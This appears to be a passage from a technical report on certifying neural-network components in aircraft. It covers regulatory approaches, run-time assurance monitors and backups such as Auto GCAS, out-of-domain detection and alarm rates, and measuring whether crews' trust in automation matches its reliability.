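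Paul and colleagues offered their sample requirements only as illustrations, and in a real project the Intent argument would fail until engineers replaced them. One requires the training data to include all known, non-malicious variations in the images that could affect the answer, so it doesn't cover variations nobody has thought of. Another requires the system to compute the angle between the aeroplane and the runway but doesn't set an accuracy, so a system with a 20-degree error could satisfy it.

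No requirement on a network can guarantee the right answer to every new image, so the study also places a requirement on the flight management system, which receives the answers. The system must announce a failure after ten cycles of disagreement. The usefulness of this requirement depends on the cycle rate, which it doesn't specify. At ten cycles a second, an aeroplane rolling at 100 knots travels about 50 metres before the announcement, and a two-degree heading error moves it less than two metres sideways. At one cycle a second, the rate at which researchers collected the images, it travels about 500 metres and drifts 18 metres, almost to the edge of a 45-metre runway.

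It also doesn't specify what happens after the announcement. If the system stops using the networks, the aeroplane no longer steers incorrectly but loses steering, which is also catastrophic, unless a pilot or a separate system can steer. Paul and colleagues considered versions with and without a supervising pilot, and chose the three-camera arrangement as a simple example of catching errors. A maker would still have to add a way to keep the aeroplane on the runway.

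The argument also depends on engineers verifying the camera's image processing separately, aircraft and test images going through identical processing, and conventional parts meeting existing standards. Unlike the draft industry standard, it leaves the image processing outside the learned component. Dividing the work this way is reasonable, but a mistake could fall outside both teams' checks.

The study provides a template for a level A argument but not the evidence to complete one. The template is still useful because it lets an assessor see which premise lacks support. With only a high test score, the assessor would have to work that out alone.

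### Rules first or cases first

Under EASA's approach, companies know what they will have to show before they spend money on a design, and competitors face the same requirements. But EASA has to write the rules with little experience of approved products. The FAA avoids this problem by learning from real applications, though a small company may struggle to plan around an agreement negotiated by a large one. Experience with cruise altitudes is also little help in assessing landing guidance, where the inputs are far more complicated and pilots have less time to notice an error.

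In practice, each authority borrows from the other's method. EASA applies special conditions to individual projects, and the FAA relies on industry to write common standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that any remaining differences will force companies to do the work twice, which could make some safety improvements too expensive. They recommend that the authorities run joint pilot projects and accept each other's findings under the existing aviation safety agreement between the United States and the European Union.

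Engineers also disagree about what to judge. At the panel that Evans covered, Ford argued for verifying a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether it uses a neural network or conventional code. He said pilots care that it works and that it alerts them if it fails. He has a good point, since a wrong answer endangers passengers equally whichever kind of software produced it, and nobody has shown that careful training records lead to a particular failure rate.

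Whether behavioural evidence alone is enough depends on how much harm a failure could cause. By the 3/T rule, testers would need 300,000 failure-free hours to support the limit for a major failure condition, which 100 airliners might fly in a year. A minor condition would require 3,000 hours, but a catastrophic one would require more than testers could feasibly fly. Ford's approach therefore suits a level D function but can't be enough for a level A one.

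Flights also have to include the situations the software must handle. Jon Damush, the head of the avionics company uAvionix, told the panel that Iris Automation had flown more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train its detection software. If a company flew the same number again solely to test the software, and it missed nothing, the company could claim with 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than about one aircraft in 5,700. That would be useful evidence for a system that helps a pilot watch for other aircraft, but a drone with no pilot would need much more.

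For the more dangerous functions, authorities need evidence about the training data and process as well as test results. An examiner who knows that the training images contained no snow can ask for tests in snow, which someone who saw only the results might never think to request. But training records can't replace tests of the installed network, so the FAA's criticism of the draft standard is also justified.

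The two sides will also have to agree on updates. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, suggested periodically improving a trained model without full recertification. This could fix faults sooner, but neither authority has decided how much retesting such an update would need.

### What authorities have approved

Only one agreement with an authority is well documented, and it covers a function that gives advice:

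| Learned function | Assurance level | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Collins's recommended cruising altitude | D | FAA approved the method of showing compliance |
| Daedalean's visual detection of other aircraft | C sought | Under joint FAA and EASA review in October 2025 |
| Runway alignment after touchdown | A assumed | Hypothetical study |

The issue paper for Collins settled what evidence the FAA would accept. It did not by itself approve equipment for installation in an aircraft.

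Daedalean has been seeking level C approval for aeroplane and helicopter versions of its cockpit vision systems, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025). In October 2025, AOPA, the American association of private pilots and aircraft owners, reported that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation.

EASA's expected dates for its first AI approval have slipped repeatedly. In October 2024, its AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said its framework would allow a first level 1 approval in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Soudain later suggested that EASA might certify a traffic detector early in 2026 (CAPA, *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*). In September 2026, EASA's paper for Asian and Pacific regulators still described AI assistance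 for aircrew as something companies were exploring, and its list of recent achievements included no approved airborne product.

In July 2026, EASA approved a system for Embraer's E2 airliners that warns pilots when they are likely to run off the end of a runway. This shouldn't count as the first approval of a learned component unless Embraer or EASA says that the system contains one. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, reported that EASA's first AI certifications might be for systems of this kind. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) describes the E2 system as using "predictive algorithms", which engineers can write from the physics of braking without training anything.

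## Run-time monitors, backups and alerts for learned components

If engineers can't show that a neural network is reliable enough, they can try to limit the harm from its errors. One way is to add a *run-time monitor*, a separate function that checks the network during operation and switches to a backup or alerts the crew when the aircraft reaches a limit. This works best when the danger can be defined physically, such as too little height to pull up. When the danger is a plausible but wrong answer, the monitor has to rely on other signs of error, which are much weaker.

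### Trusted parts around an untrusted one

The X-62A's safety trips are one example of this arrangement, called *run-time assurance*. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards body ASTM, describes a general version. This edition, F3269-21, replaced one from 2017, and ASTM still lists it as active. Its drafters had drones in mind but thought parts of it might suit crewed aircraft.

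The standard starts with a *complex function*, meaning anything that its makers haven't developed by accepted aviation methods. A neural network qualifies, and so does a commercial part whose source code nobody can obtain. Four trusted parts surround it:

| Part | Job | Example in a drone with a learned autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Rejects impossible or inconsistent data | Compares height from air pressure with height from radar |
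| Safety monitor | Chooses which function is in charge | Calculates whether the drone can still pull up in time |
| Switch | Passes on one function's commands at a time | Disconnects the network when the monitor selects the backup |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe | Levels the wings and climbs |

Designers must develop these four parts to the assurance level that the safety assessment demands, but they can develop the network to a lower one. Developers can then change the network after approval with less repeated work, which would help if it needs retraining. ASTM tells designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function. Suppose the network endangers the drone once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to save it once in 10,000 attempts. The drone is then lost about once in 10 million hours. If the network endangers the drone ten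 times as often, the drone is lost about once in 1 million hours.

The monitor and the backup provide protection only where both work, and the standard calls this overlap *coverage*. If the monitor has terrain data for a whole region but the backup can't climb steeply enough to clear the walls of some narrow valleys, those valleys are outside the coverage, and the drone must not fly there under the network's control. The hypothetical level A system for steering an aeroplane after touchdown had a monitor but no backup, so by this definition it had no coverage.

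### Switching while the backup can still recover

The monitor has to switch before the backup runs out of room. Suppose the drone is sinking at a speed *v*, the backup takes a time *t* to start working, and it then accelerates the drone upwards at a rate *a*. During the delay, the drone loses a height of *v* × *t*. It loses another *v*² ÷ 2*a* before it stops sinking, so the monitor must switch while the height is still at least

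*v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ 2*a* + a safety margin

A 5 g pull makes a fair example. One of those five g only holds the drone up, which leaves about 40 metres per second squared to stop the descent. With a delay of one second and a margin of 30 metres, the monitor would need to switch at these heights:

| Sink rate | Lost during the delay | Lost during the pull-up | Minimum height for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
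| 50 m/s | 50 m | 31 m | 111 m |
| 100 m/s | 100 m | 125 m | 255 m |
| 150 m/s | 150 m | 281 m | 461 m |

With a fixed limit of 250 metres, the monitor would interrupt a gentle descent almost three seconds too early. In the steepest descent it would act too late, because after the delay the drone would have 100 metres left and need 281 to recover. The monitor therefore has to calculate its limit from the sink rate.

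These figures also assume that the sink rate stays constant during the delay, but a learned autopilot might push the nose down harder in that time. If this added 10 metres per second squared of downward acceleration, the drone would lose 105 metres during the delay and start its pull-up at a sink rate of 110 metres per second, losing another 151 metres. The total loss would be 31 metres more than in the table and just exceed the whole margin. Designers who can't predict the network's commands have to assume it will send the worst possible one before the switch takes effect.

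The standard uses two limits for this. The aircraft must never cross the *predefined bounds*, and crossing them counts as a failure of the run-time assurance system even if nothing is damaged. The *trigger threshold* lies inside those bounds, and the monitor switches to the recovery function when the aircraft reaches it. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor's reading to the end of the recovery.

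### Auto GCAS

The best-known flown example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. It is designed to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot has passed out, become disoriented or focused too hard on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

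The computer uses the aircraft's position, speed and known performance to predict the path the aircraft would follow through a recovery, then compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, recovery begins the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, though the pilot can override the autopilot.

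ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as a worked example of its standard. In this example, the pilot is the complex function, because a licensed pilot can still faint.

Two of Auto GCAS's requirements conflict. According to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, the system must prevent collisions but activate only when one would otherwise happen. An early recovery is safer for the aircraft but may spoil an attack or a low pass that the pilot had under control. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Auto GCAS, unlike earlier systems, works from the calculated time to impact, so it can wait longer before activating.

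Testers flew 103 flights, ending in autumn 2010, and Air Combat Command counts 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 560 would fail. They are evidence only against missed recoveries. To find needless recoveries, testers have to fly close to the ground in ways that a competent pilot would consider safe, and check that the system does nothing. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the last flight went over Death Valley and the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada. Rough terrain like that is a good place to look for both kinds of error.

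In 2016, a student pilot training in Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn in an F-16. The jet dived until Auto GCAS rolled it upright and began to pull up, and the pilot regained consciousness in time to help pull up.

In the latest published count, from December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported this with the news that Israel's F-16s would get the system. Lockheed Martin's undated page gives the same figures, so they may be older than the statement. An earlier AFRL count, in which the most recent save was in July 2020, listed 11 pilots and ten aircraft saved.

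Counting saves requires judging whether the pilot would have recovered alone. The F-22 has a different version of the system, and Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that Lockheed Martin counts one definite save for it, while the Air Force Safety Center counts three. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes in the F-16. A tally of saves can't confirm that figure, since it leaves out needless recoveries and crashes that the system failed to prevent, but it is still strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies. The F-35 has had it since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will fit it to two more types.

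Engineers wrote the rules that Auto GCAS uses to predict the path and start the recovery, so it is not a learned component, although some news reports describe it as artificial intelligence. Its record therefore supports using a simple monitor and backup around something unpredictable. It doesn't show that a learned monitor would do as well, or that a monitor can catch errors that have no such clear physical limit.

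### When no simple limit defines failure

If the network that locates the runway places it 30 metres too far left, the aeroplane will descend smoothly towards the grass. Its speed, bank and sink rate will look normal until it is too low to recover, so a monitor has to check for signs of error in the image, the network itself or other sensors.

An *out-of-domain detector* checks whether a new image resembles the training data. In one common design, engineers store the numbers that the network's inner layers produce for each training image, and in flight the detector measures how far the new image's numbers are from the stored ones. In another, a second network learns to compress and rebuild training images. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy triggers an alert.

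The Department of Defense warns that nobody knows how black-box AI components will perform in untested scenarios. A detector that flags unfamiliar images may at least recognise such a scenario, but the network won't necessarily get those images wrong. For example, a new hangar beside the runway may trigger the detector even though it does no harm. It is worse when the detector accepts an image that the network gets wrong. The TaxiNet network steered badly on bright, clear afternoons because of the aeroplane's own shadow. If its training images had included such shadows, a detector would probably have accepted the images that caused the failures.

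Ordinary software can check part of the operational design domain more reliably than the detector can. It can calculate the height of the sun from the time and the aircraft's position, and use a database to check whether the network was trained on that type of runway surface. The detector is then needed only for conditions that no instrument measures, such as faded paint.

*Uncertainty estimates* come from the network itself. When the aircraft is 3 km from the runway, the monitor might accept a position if the network's estimated error is below 20 metres, with the limit falling to 5 metres closer to the runway. This check catches blurred and ambiguous pictures if testers have shown that the estimates are well calibrated. It can't catch a confident error, where the position is wrong but the estimated error is small.

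*Cross-checks* compare a network's answer with other information. One such check needs no extra sensor. The runway's four corners have eight coordinates in the picture, and the aeroplane's position and attitude are only six unknowns, which leaves two surplus numbers for testing whether the corners are consistent. Valentin, Katz and Carneiro, whose runway network estimates its own uncertainty, adapted a satellite-navigation method that uses surplus measurements in this way to reject faulty answers. They evaluated their system on runway images, which can't show how an aeroplane and its crew would cope with a rejection. The monitor also accepts a wrong answer if the network moves all four corners to where they would appear from a slightly different position, because the corners are still consistent.

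A comparison with satellite navigation can close that gap, but only for large errors. Suppose the network's sideways error is typically 3 metres and the satellite receiver's is 5. If both errors follow a bell curve and are independent, the typical difference between them is √(3² + 5²), or about 5.8 metres. To avoid frequent false alarms, engineers might set the limit at three times that, 17.5 metres. A steady 10-metre error in the network would then trigger an alert in only about one comparison in ten. Averaging over time would reduce random error, but a satellite receiver's error often drifts slowly, so successive comparisons add little information.

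Engineers can also check successive answers against each other. At ten frames a second, a sideways jump of 5 metres between frames would mean the aeroplane was moving sideways at 50 metres per second, which is impossible on a normal approach. This check catches sudden errors but misses an error that stays the same from frame to frame. Tools such as Copilot and R2U2 let engineers write such a rule in a precise notation instead of programming the monitor by hand. Agogino and colleagues include both tools in their survey of ways to support the assurance of learned components.

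None of these methods is as dependable as a height limit. The FAA's *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* assessed run-time assurance among other techniques and still called for more work on real-time monitoring.

### How many alarms would be real

A detector can have impressive scores and still be wrong most times it sounds. Suppose that 1 landing in 1,000 takes place outside the network's domain. The detector catches 95% of these and gives a false alarm on 1% of the others. In 100,000 landings:

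- 100 are out of domain, and the detector catches 95 of them.
- 99,900 are in the domain, and the detector gives a false alarm on 999.

That makes 1,094 alarms, of which 95 are real, or about 9%. The detector's scores are good, but ordinary landings outnumber unfamiliar ones so heavily that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than real ones. The network may also handle some of the scenes that trigger real alarms correctly. If it gets half of those scenes wrong, only about 4% of all alarms coincide with a wrong answer.

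Engineers can make the detector less sensitive, at a price. These invented settings show the exchange:

| Real cases caught | False alarms on normal landings | Share of alarms that are real | Cases missed in 100,000 landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 2% | 1 |
| 95% | 1% | 9% | 5 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 44% | 20 |

Requiring two detectors to agree should raise the share of alarms that are real. If each has the middle row's scores and they err independently, 90% of the alarms are real and the pair misses about ten cases. The actual percentage would be lower, because two detectors that look at the same picture will often react to the same harmless hangar.

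A false-alarm rate also needs a unit, such as per frame or per landing. Three minutes of approach at ten frames a second produce 1,800 frames. If each frame independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, almost every landing would have at least one. To limit false alarms to 1% of landings, the detector could give one on only about one frame in 180,000. Real errors cluster, which makes the requirement less strict. The detector can also wait for several suspicious frames in a row, but waiting uses up time that the backup may need. Under the ASTM standard, designers should specify an acceptable false-alarm rate for the aircraft as a whole, but the standard doesn't suggest a number.

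### What to tell the crew

When the backup is a pilot, the monitor has to produce an alert that has a clear meaning, gives the pilot enough time to respond and leads to one action. "AI confidence low" meets none of these requirements. A pilot can't tell from it whether the aeroplane is in the wrong place, and different pilots would do different things. "Landing guidance unreliable: go around" is better. The crew doesn't need to know whether glare or fresh paint caused the problem, because abandoning the approach deals with both. This alert would be classed as a warning under the general alerting rules.

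The calculation used for the drone also gives the time an airliner needs, but the delay is much longer. At 140 knots on a normal approach, an airliner descends at about 3.8 metres per second. If the detector takes three seconds to confirm a problem and the crew takes 11 seconds to respond (the upper end of the range from the 1980s simulator studies), the aeroplane descends 53 metres in that time. If it sinks another 15 metres before it starts to climb, the detector has to pick up the problem while the aeroplane is at least 68 metres up, about 18 seconds before touchdown.

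Below that height, the designer can't rely on the crew. An automatic go-around with a one-second delay would work down to about 30 metres, or eight seconds before touchdown. For the last few seconds, the aeroplane would need a different backup, such as inertial guidance that starts from the last position the network and another sensor agreed on.

The best alert comes much earlier, before the descent. If ordinary software detects by then that the sun will be too low or the runway is unsuitable, it can alert the crew that vision guidance won't be available at this airport. They then have several minutes to choose another kind of approach before anything has gone wrong. The crew should also be alerted when the monitor itself has failed. Otherwise its failure is latent, and they may keep relying on the network without protection.

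### Causes that defeat the monitor too

The earlier estimate of one lost drone in 10 million hours assumed that the network's errors have no effect on the monitor or backup. If 1% of those errors came from a cause that also disables the monitor, the drone would be lost about once in 100,000 hours, or 100 times as often, however well the monitor works the rest of the time.

A fogged camera lens can mislead both the runway network and a detector that uses the same picture. Shared errors in training data can also make both fail. If engineers train the detector on images with the same mislabelled runway, it will classify the wrong answer as normal. A satellite cross-check avoids both problems, but it is not independent if the network's image software uses satellite position to decide which part of the picture to examine.

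Auto GCAS also depends on other equipment. AFRL says it relies on GPS and a terrain database, so it can't protect a pilot from a new mast that isn't in the database. On 6 January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16 disappeared over the sea at night after its pilot, Captain Hsin Po-yi, reported a mission computer fault. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that the fault kept him from seeing his flight path or determining his altitude. The aircraft didn't have Auto GCAS, and Taiwan's air force pressed for faster installation. But Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, said the system takes its data from the mission computer and so would not have worked if that computer had failed, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). If he is right, one failure could have disabled both the pilot's instruments and Auto GCAS.

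Failure injection is a good way to look for these links. Testers can blind the camera, corrupt the map or cut power to a shared computer, and check whether the monitor still works.

### The cost of frequent handovers

Every handover adds some risk. The backup may start with its controls in the wrong position and jolt the aircraft, or the crew may lose track of which system is flying, as the XQ-58A's display could have allowed. If one handover in 100,000 goes wrong and the monitor switches ten times an hour, a handover will go wrong once in 10,000 hours on average, which is ten times the limit for a major failure condition.

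A poorly designed switching rule can produce many handovers in quick succession, which ASTM calls *chattering*. Suppose the drone's backup takes over at a sink rate of 100 metres per second and returns control as soon as the rate falls to 99. The network dives again and the backup takes over again, with the drone losing height each time. Designers can prevent this by making the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for removing it. The monitor might return control only after the drone has climbed for five seconds, and keep the backup in control until landing after a second intervention.

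Frequent switching may also mean that the network isn't good enough. If a drone spends a third of its flight on the backup, its operator gets only the simple system's performance for that time, and the drone also has to handle the handovers. Flight testers should record how often the monitor intervenes and why. A sudden rise in interventions after retraining is a reason to go back to the previous version of the network, even if the backup has saved the aircraft every time.

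## Measuring whether crews' trust matches reliability

A monitor's alert is useful only if the crew acts on it, and crews are less likely to act after too many false alarms. Pilots who have never seen a system fail may also stop checking it. Test teams therefore need to find out how crews will use a system as well as how often it works.

*Trustworthiness* is how well a system does its job in a given situation. *Trust*, as defined in the review *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), is a person's attitude that something will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. *Reliance* is what the person does, such as leaving the autopilot on. A pilot may trust an autopilot and still fly by hand for practice, or distrust it and use it anyway because they have too much else to do. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) warns testers against looking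 only at the technology, because trust also depends on the person and the context.

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See also consider its *resolution*, which is how finely it follows changes in the system's capability. For example, if a network that finds the runway is right on 99.9% of approaches by day and 95% at night, a crew that watches it equally closely at both times has trust with poor resolution. *Specificity* is whether people judge each part of a system separately, and whether they adjust as conditions change. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment in which fighter pilots worked with several drones, one of them unreliable. Their distrust of that drone did not spread to the others, though it added to their workload. The researcher Joseph Lyons cautioned that this was one study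 and needed repeating.

Too much trust can lead to overreliance. Lee and See cite an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the aeroplane, although their one-sentence account mentions no other causes. Too little trust can lead to disuse. Before Auto GCAS, the F-16 had six systems that warned pilots about the ground. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the warnings often sounded too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off, and the accident rate per flight hour did not change.

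### What each measure can miss

Questionnaires are cheap, but the answers may not match the system's reliability or the crew's behaviour. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of research on trust in autonomous systems, describes an experiment in which a system highlighted important data for pilots. Changing the system's reliability affected the outcome but had no measurable effect on pilots' reported trust. Lee and See describe a study in which people who scored high on a test of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. A test team that used the scores to identify careless operators would have picked the wrong people. The questions may also suit one kind of system but not another. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a study of an aid for judging weather hazards,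 found that the distrust items on a standard scale did not fit that kind of aid well.

Takeover rates are an imperfect measure of trust because pilots take over for many reasons. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 hours of tests on a two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. The test pilot sometimes took over during taxiing because the automation accelerated and braked more gently than he or she liked. A simple count would include this impatience as distrust. During take-off, the pilot left the automation on but kept a hand over the disconnect switch, which suggests some worry that a takeover count would miss.

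Two pilots and three engineers estimated their own trust for this study, long after the flights, by watching cockpit videos and looking at data that included the number and timing of disconnections. Because they had seen the disconnection data, their estimates can't show independently that disconnections measure trust. Several authors also worked for Ribbit, which developed the automation.

The time a pilot takes to intervene depends on surprise and attention as well as trust. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, volunteers monitored an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles. The autopilot chose the wrong side in 40% of trials in one condition and 7% in the other, yet mind wandering did not depend on its reliability. A slow response may therefore come from distraction, even in a pilot who doesn't trust the system.

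Eye trackers and heart monitors record continuously without interrupting the pilot, but their readings can be ambiguous. A pilot may stare at a display because it is useful or because they distrust it. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, compared pilots' heart rates within 30 seconds of learning whether a decision had been right with their heart rates during the rest of a simulated mission. The difference was statistically significant, but only about a fourteenth of the normal spread of the readings, and it could also reflect excitement at hitting a target. The simulator's metal shell had blocked much of the wireless data, and the researchers described the result as preliminary.

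Pilots' choices under risk can reveal how much they trust automation, even when they won't say so. In some of the tests that Wang and colleagues reviewed, the aeroplane had to rock back and forth at increasing speed so that engineers could measure its response. Pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the automation was, although they knew that it had finer control. This shows a limit to their reliance on it, but part of the cause may have been the discomfort of being thrown about by commands that weren't their own. In a simulator, where a bad choice hurts nobody, pilots may accept risks that they would refuse in the air.

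### Judging each intervention

Suppose two crews each fly 1,000 simulated approaches with the runway network, which goes dangerously wrong on 20 of them. Both crews take over 20 times:

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers when the network was wrong | 18 | 2 |
| Takeovers when it was right | 2 | 18 |
| Dangerous errors missed | 2 | 18 |
| Share of dangerous errors caught | 90% | 10% |

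Both crews intervened the same number of times, but crew A's reliance follows the network's reliability and crew B's hardly does. To tell the crews apart, testers have to judge whether each takeover was warranted. They also have to review the approaches on which nobody intervened, because those include the 18 errors that crew B missed.

Robert Joslin, a former military and FAA test pilot, proposed a way to record interventions in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025). His Pilot Intervention Rating Scale follows the pattern of the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots have long used to rate how an aircraft handles by answering a series of yes-or-no questions. The evaluator asks whether the pilot intervened, whether the flight could continue under normal procedures and whether anyone's safety was in danger. The rating then depends on whether the pilot could use an existing procedure or had to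 improvise:

| Condition | What the pilot's action avoided | Existing procedure | Improvised procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Inconvenience | 1 | 2 |
| Abnormal | Minor damage or injury | 3 | 4 |
| Emergency | Major damage, serious injury or death | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the runway network guides an airliner towards a taxiway and the pilot abandons the approach. If the evaluator judges that people were in danger, the rating is 5 when the pilot followed the published go-around procedure and 6 when the pilot had to improvise to regain control. Testers can use a rating of 6 to find where a checklist is missing.

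Joslin also wants someone to check whether each intervention preserved or reduced safety margins. This is the hardest part because once the pilot takes over, no one can see what the system would have done next. Testers could restart a simulation from the recorded moment and let the system continue, but the answer would depend on the simulation's accuracy. The ratings give only an order, so a 6 is not twice as bad as a 3, and an average would mean little. The scale is still a proposal. It measures how much harm the pilot prevented, so testers would need other evidence to judge whether the pilot's trust was justified.

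### What F-16 pilots thought of Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS, the system that pulls an F-16 out of a dive, is a good subject for trust research because pilots can turn it off. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a slide presentation, describes how pilots put up "fierce resistance" to the system despite the lives it might save.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. Needless activations mattered most to them. The system's designers had ranked "do not impede" above "avoid collision", and had measured what pilots would tolerate by having them fly towards the ground and pull up when they reached their comfort limit. Those pilots then rated their anxiety, so that engineers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The *nuisance budget*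 is the time between the point at which pilots pull up and the last moment at which a recovery would just clear the ground. If pilots pull up 1.5 seconds before the last moment, for example, the system can act within those 1.5 seconds without annoying them.

Once the designers had dealt with needless activations, the test pilots became much more accepting of the system. They also trusted it because they had seen it work repeatedly and because its pull-up was the manoeuvre they had learned themselves. Two arrows on the head-up display move towards each other as the aircraft nears an automatic recovery, which helped the pilots anticipate it. But Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots might use the arrows to judge how low they could safely go, and so fly more dangerously than before.

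Test pilots had seen far more activations than most squadron pilots would. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), researchers interviewed operational F-16 pilots and concluded after the first year that the pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. The pilots kept a healthy scepticism and tended to blame faults on hardware, which preserved their trust in the system's logic. This was reasonable if hardware was the cause, but would have led them to trust the software too much if it was at fault.

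A survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019), found that those who considered the system useful were much more likely to use it. Ease of use was less strongly linked to how useful they found it. A one-time survey can't show which came first, because pilots who leave the system on may come to think it useful. It also doesn't show that pilots would stop relying on the system if it got worse.

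The effect of known saves is harder to isolate. Lee and See note that reputation and gossip shape people's trust before they have their own experience, so a save could persuade pilots who have never had an activation. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a large survey that researchers released in April, two months after news reports credited the system with its first save, over Syria, so the survey could not compare attitudes before and after the news. ASASI counted four confirmed saves but credited the growth in trust to interviews with pilots, visibility, a transparent design and repeated improvement.

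### Fighter pilots with AI aids

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme also tried to measure trust. According to Scielzo and Lin, it used pilots' interactions with the AI's display and records of where they looked. Researchers could use those data to tell when a pilot was checking on an agent, but to judge whether the checking was justified, they would also need to know how reliable the agent was at the time. Outsiders can't make that comparison because the X-62A team kept changing its agents and the agents' win rates are classified.

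Scielzo and Lin's own experiment had 28 participants, half of them military pilots and half with almost no flying experience. Each sat in an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to direct four uncrewed aircraft against air defences. In each of four missions, they had to sort five possible targets into real ones and decoys. The tablet gave a confidence score for each target, and participants were to treat a score above 80% as advice to attack. The experimenters controlled whether the scores were right, and participants learned after each decision whether it was correct. They could also check the combined score against each aircraft's sensor readings.

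On a scale of 1 to 5, average trust was 3.8 in the two missions with mainly good advice and 2.4 in the two with mainly bad advice. Participants also followed bad advice less often, so both trust and reliance changed appropriately. But their suspicion did not fully protect them, since they identified fewer targets correctly when the advice was bad.

Ratings of trust during the mission correlated moderately with a trust questionnaire completed afterwards (0.59, or about 35% shared variation). Only the questionnaire was significantly related to how well participants did and how often they followed the advice. Participants filled it in after learning their results, so doing well may have raised their trust rather than resulted from it.

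Scielzo and Lin also concluded that the first few pieces of advice in a mission set the level of trust, and that later changes in accuracy hardly altered it. This would matter a great deal for training, but the paper is inconsistent about which advice was wrong in two of the four missions, so the result needs checking before anyone designs a course around it.

CAE USA, the researchers' employer, paid for the study. The experimenters scripted the aid's mistakes, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether Ribbit's automation had learned its behaviour from data. Both studies are therefore better evidence of how pilots respond to automation in general than of how they respond to the odd, clustered errors of a neural network.

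### Do explanations help?

The best evidence here that explanations help comes from the Auto GCAS arrows, which test pilots said helped them predict the system's behavior. Explanations may help because, according to Lee and See, trust based only on past performance can collapse after one surprise, while trust with several foundations, including an understanding of how the system works, tends to be steadier.

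The F-16 simulator results are less encouraging. Participants had a confidence score and could inspect the data behind it, yet they still did worse when the score was wrong. Scielzo and Lin did not run the same missions without that information, so it may still have helped a little. Lyons and colleagues also did not compare pilots with and without the arrows, so neither study shows whether explanations improve calibration.

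To settle it, testers would have to vary the explanation and the correctness of the advice separately. Suppose they get these results from an aid that is right 90% of the time:

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Crews follow correct advice | 80% | 95% |
| Crews follow wrong advice | 30% | 50% |
| Right decisions overall | 79% | 90.5% |
| Wrong advice followed, per 100 decisions | 3 | 5 |

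The last two rows assume that rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision and rejecting correct advice never does. Crews make better decisions on average with the explanation, and they would probably say they liked it. They also follow wrong advice two-thirds more often, and the gap between how often they follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice shrinks from 50 percentage points to 45. If following wrong advice can kill people, this explanation has made the aircraft more dangerous. A heat map that highlights the runway could have this effect.

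The Auto GCAS arrows, by contrast, show the pilot what the system is about to do, and the pilot can compare them with the ground outside. An explanation that crews can check against something else seems safer than one that only makes the answer look well founded.

### What test teams can do before service

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems says its measures of how people work with these systems are not yet comprehensive or mature. Testers can still use the existing measures in several helpful ways.

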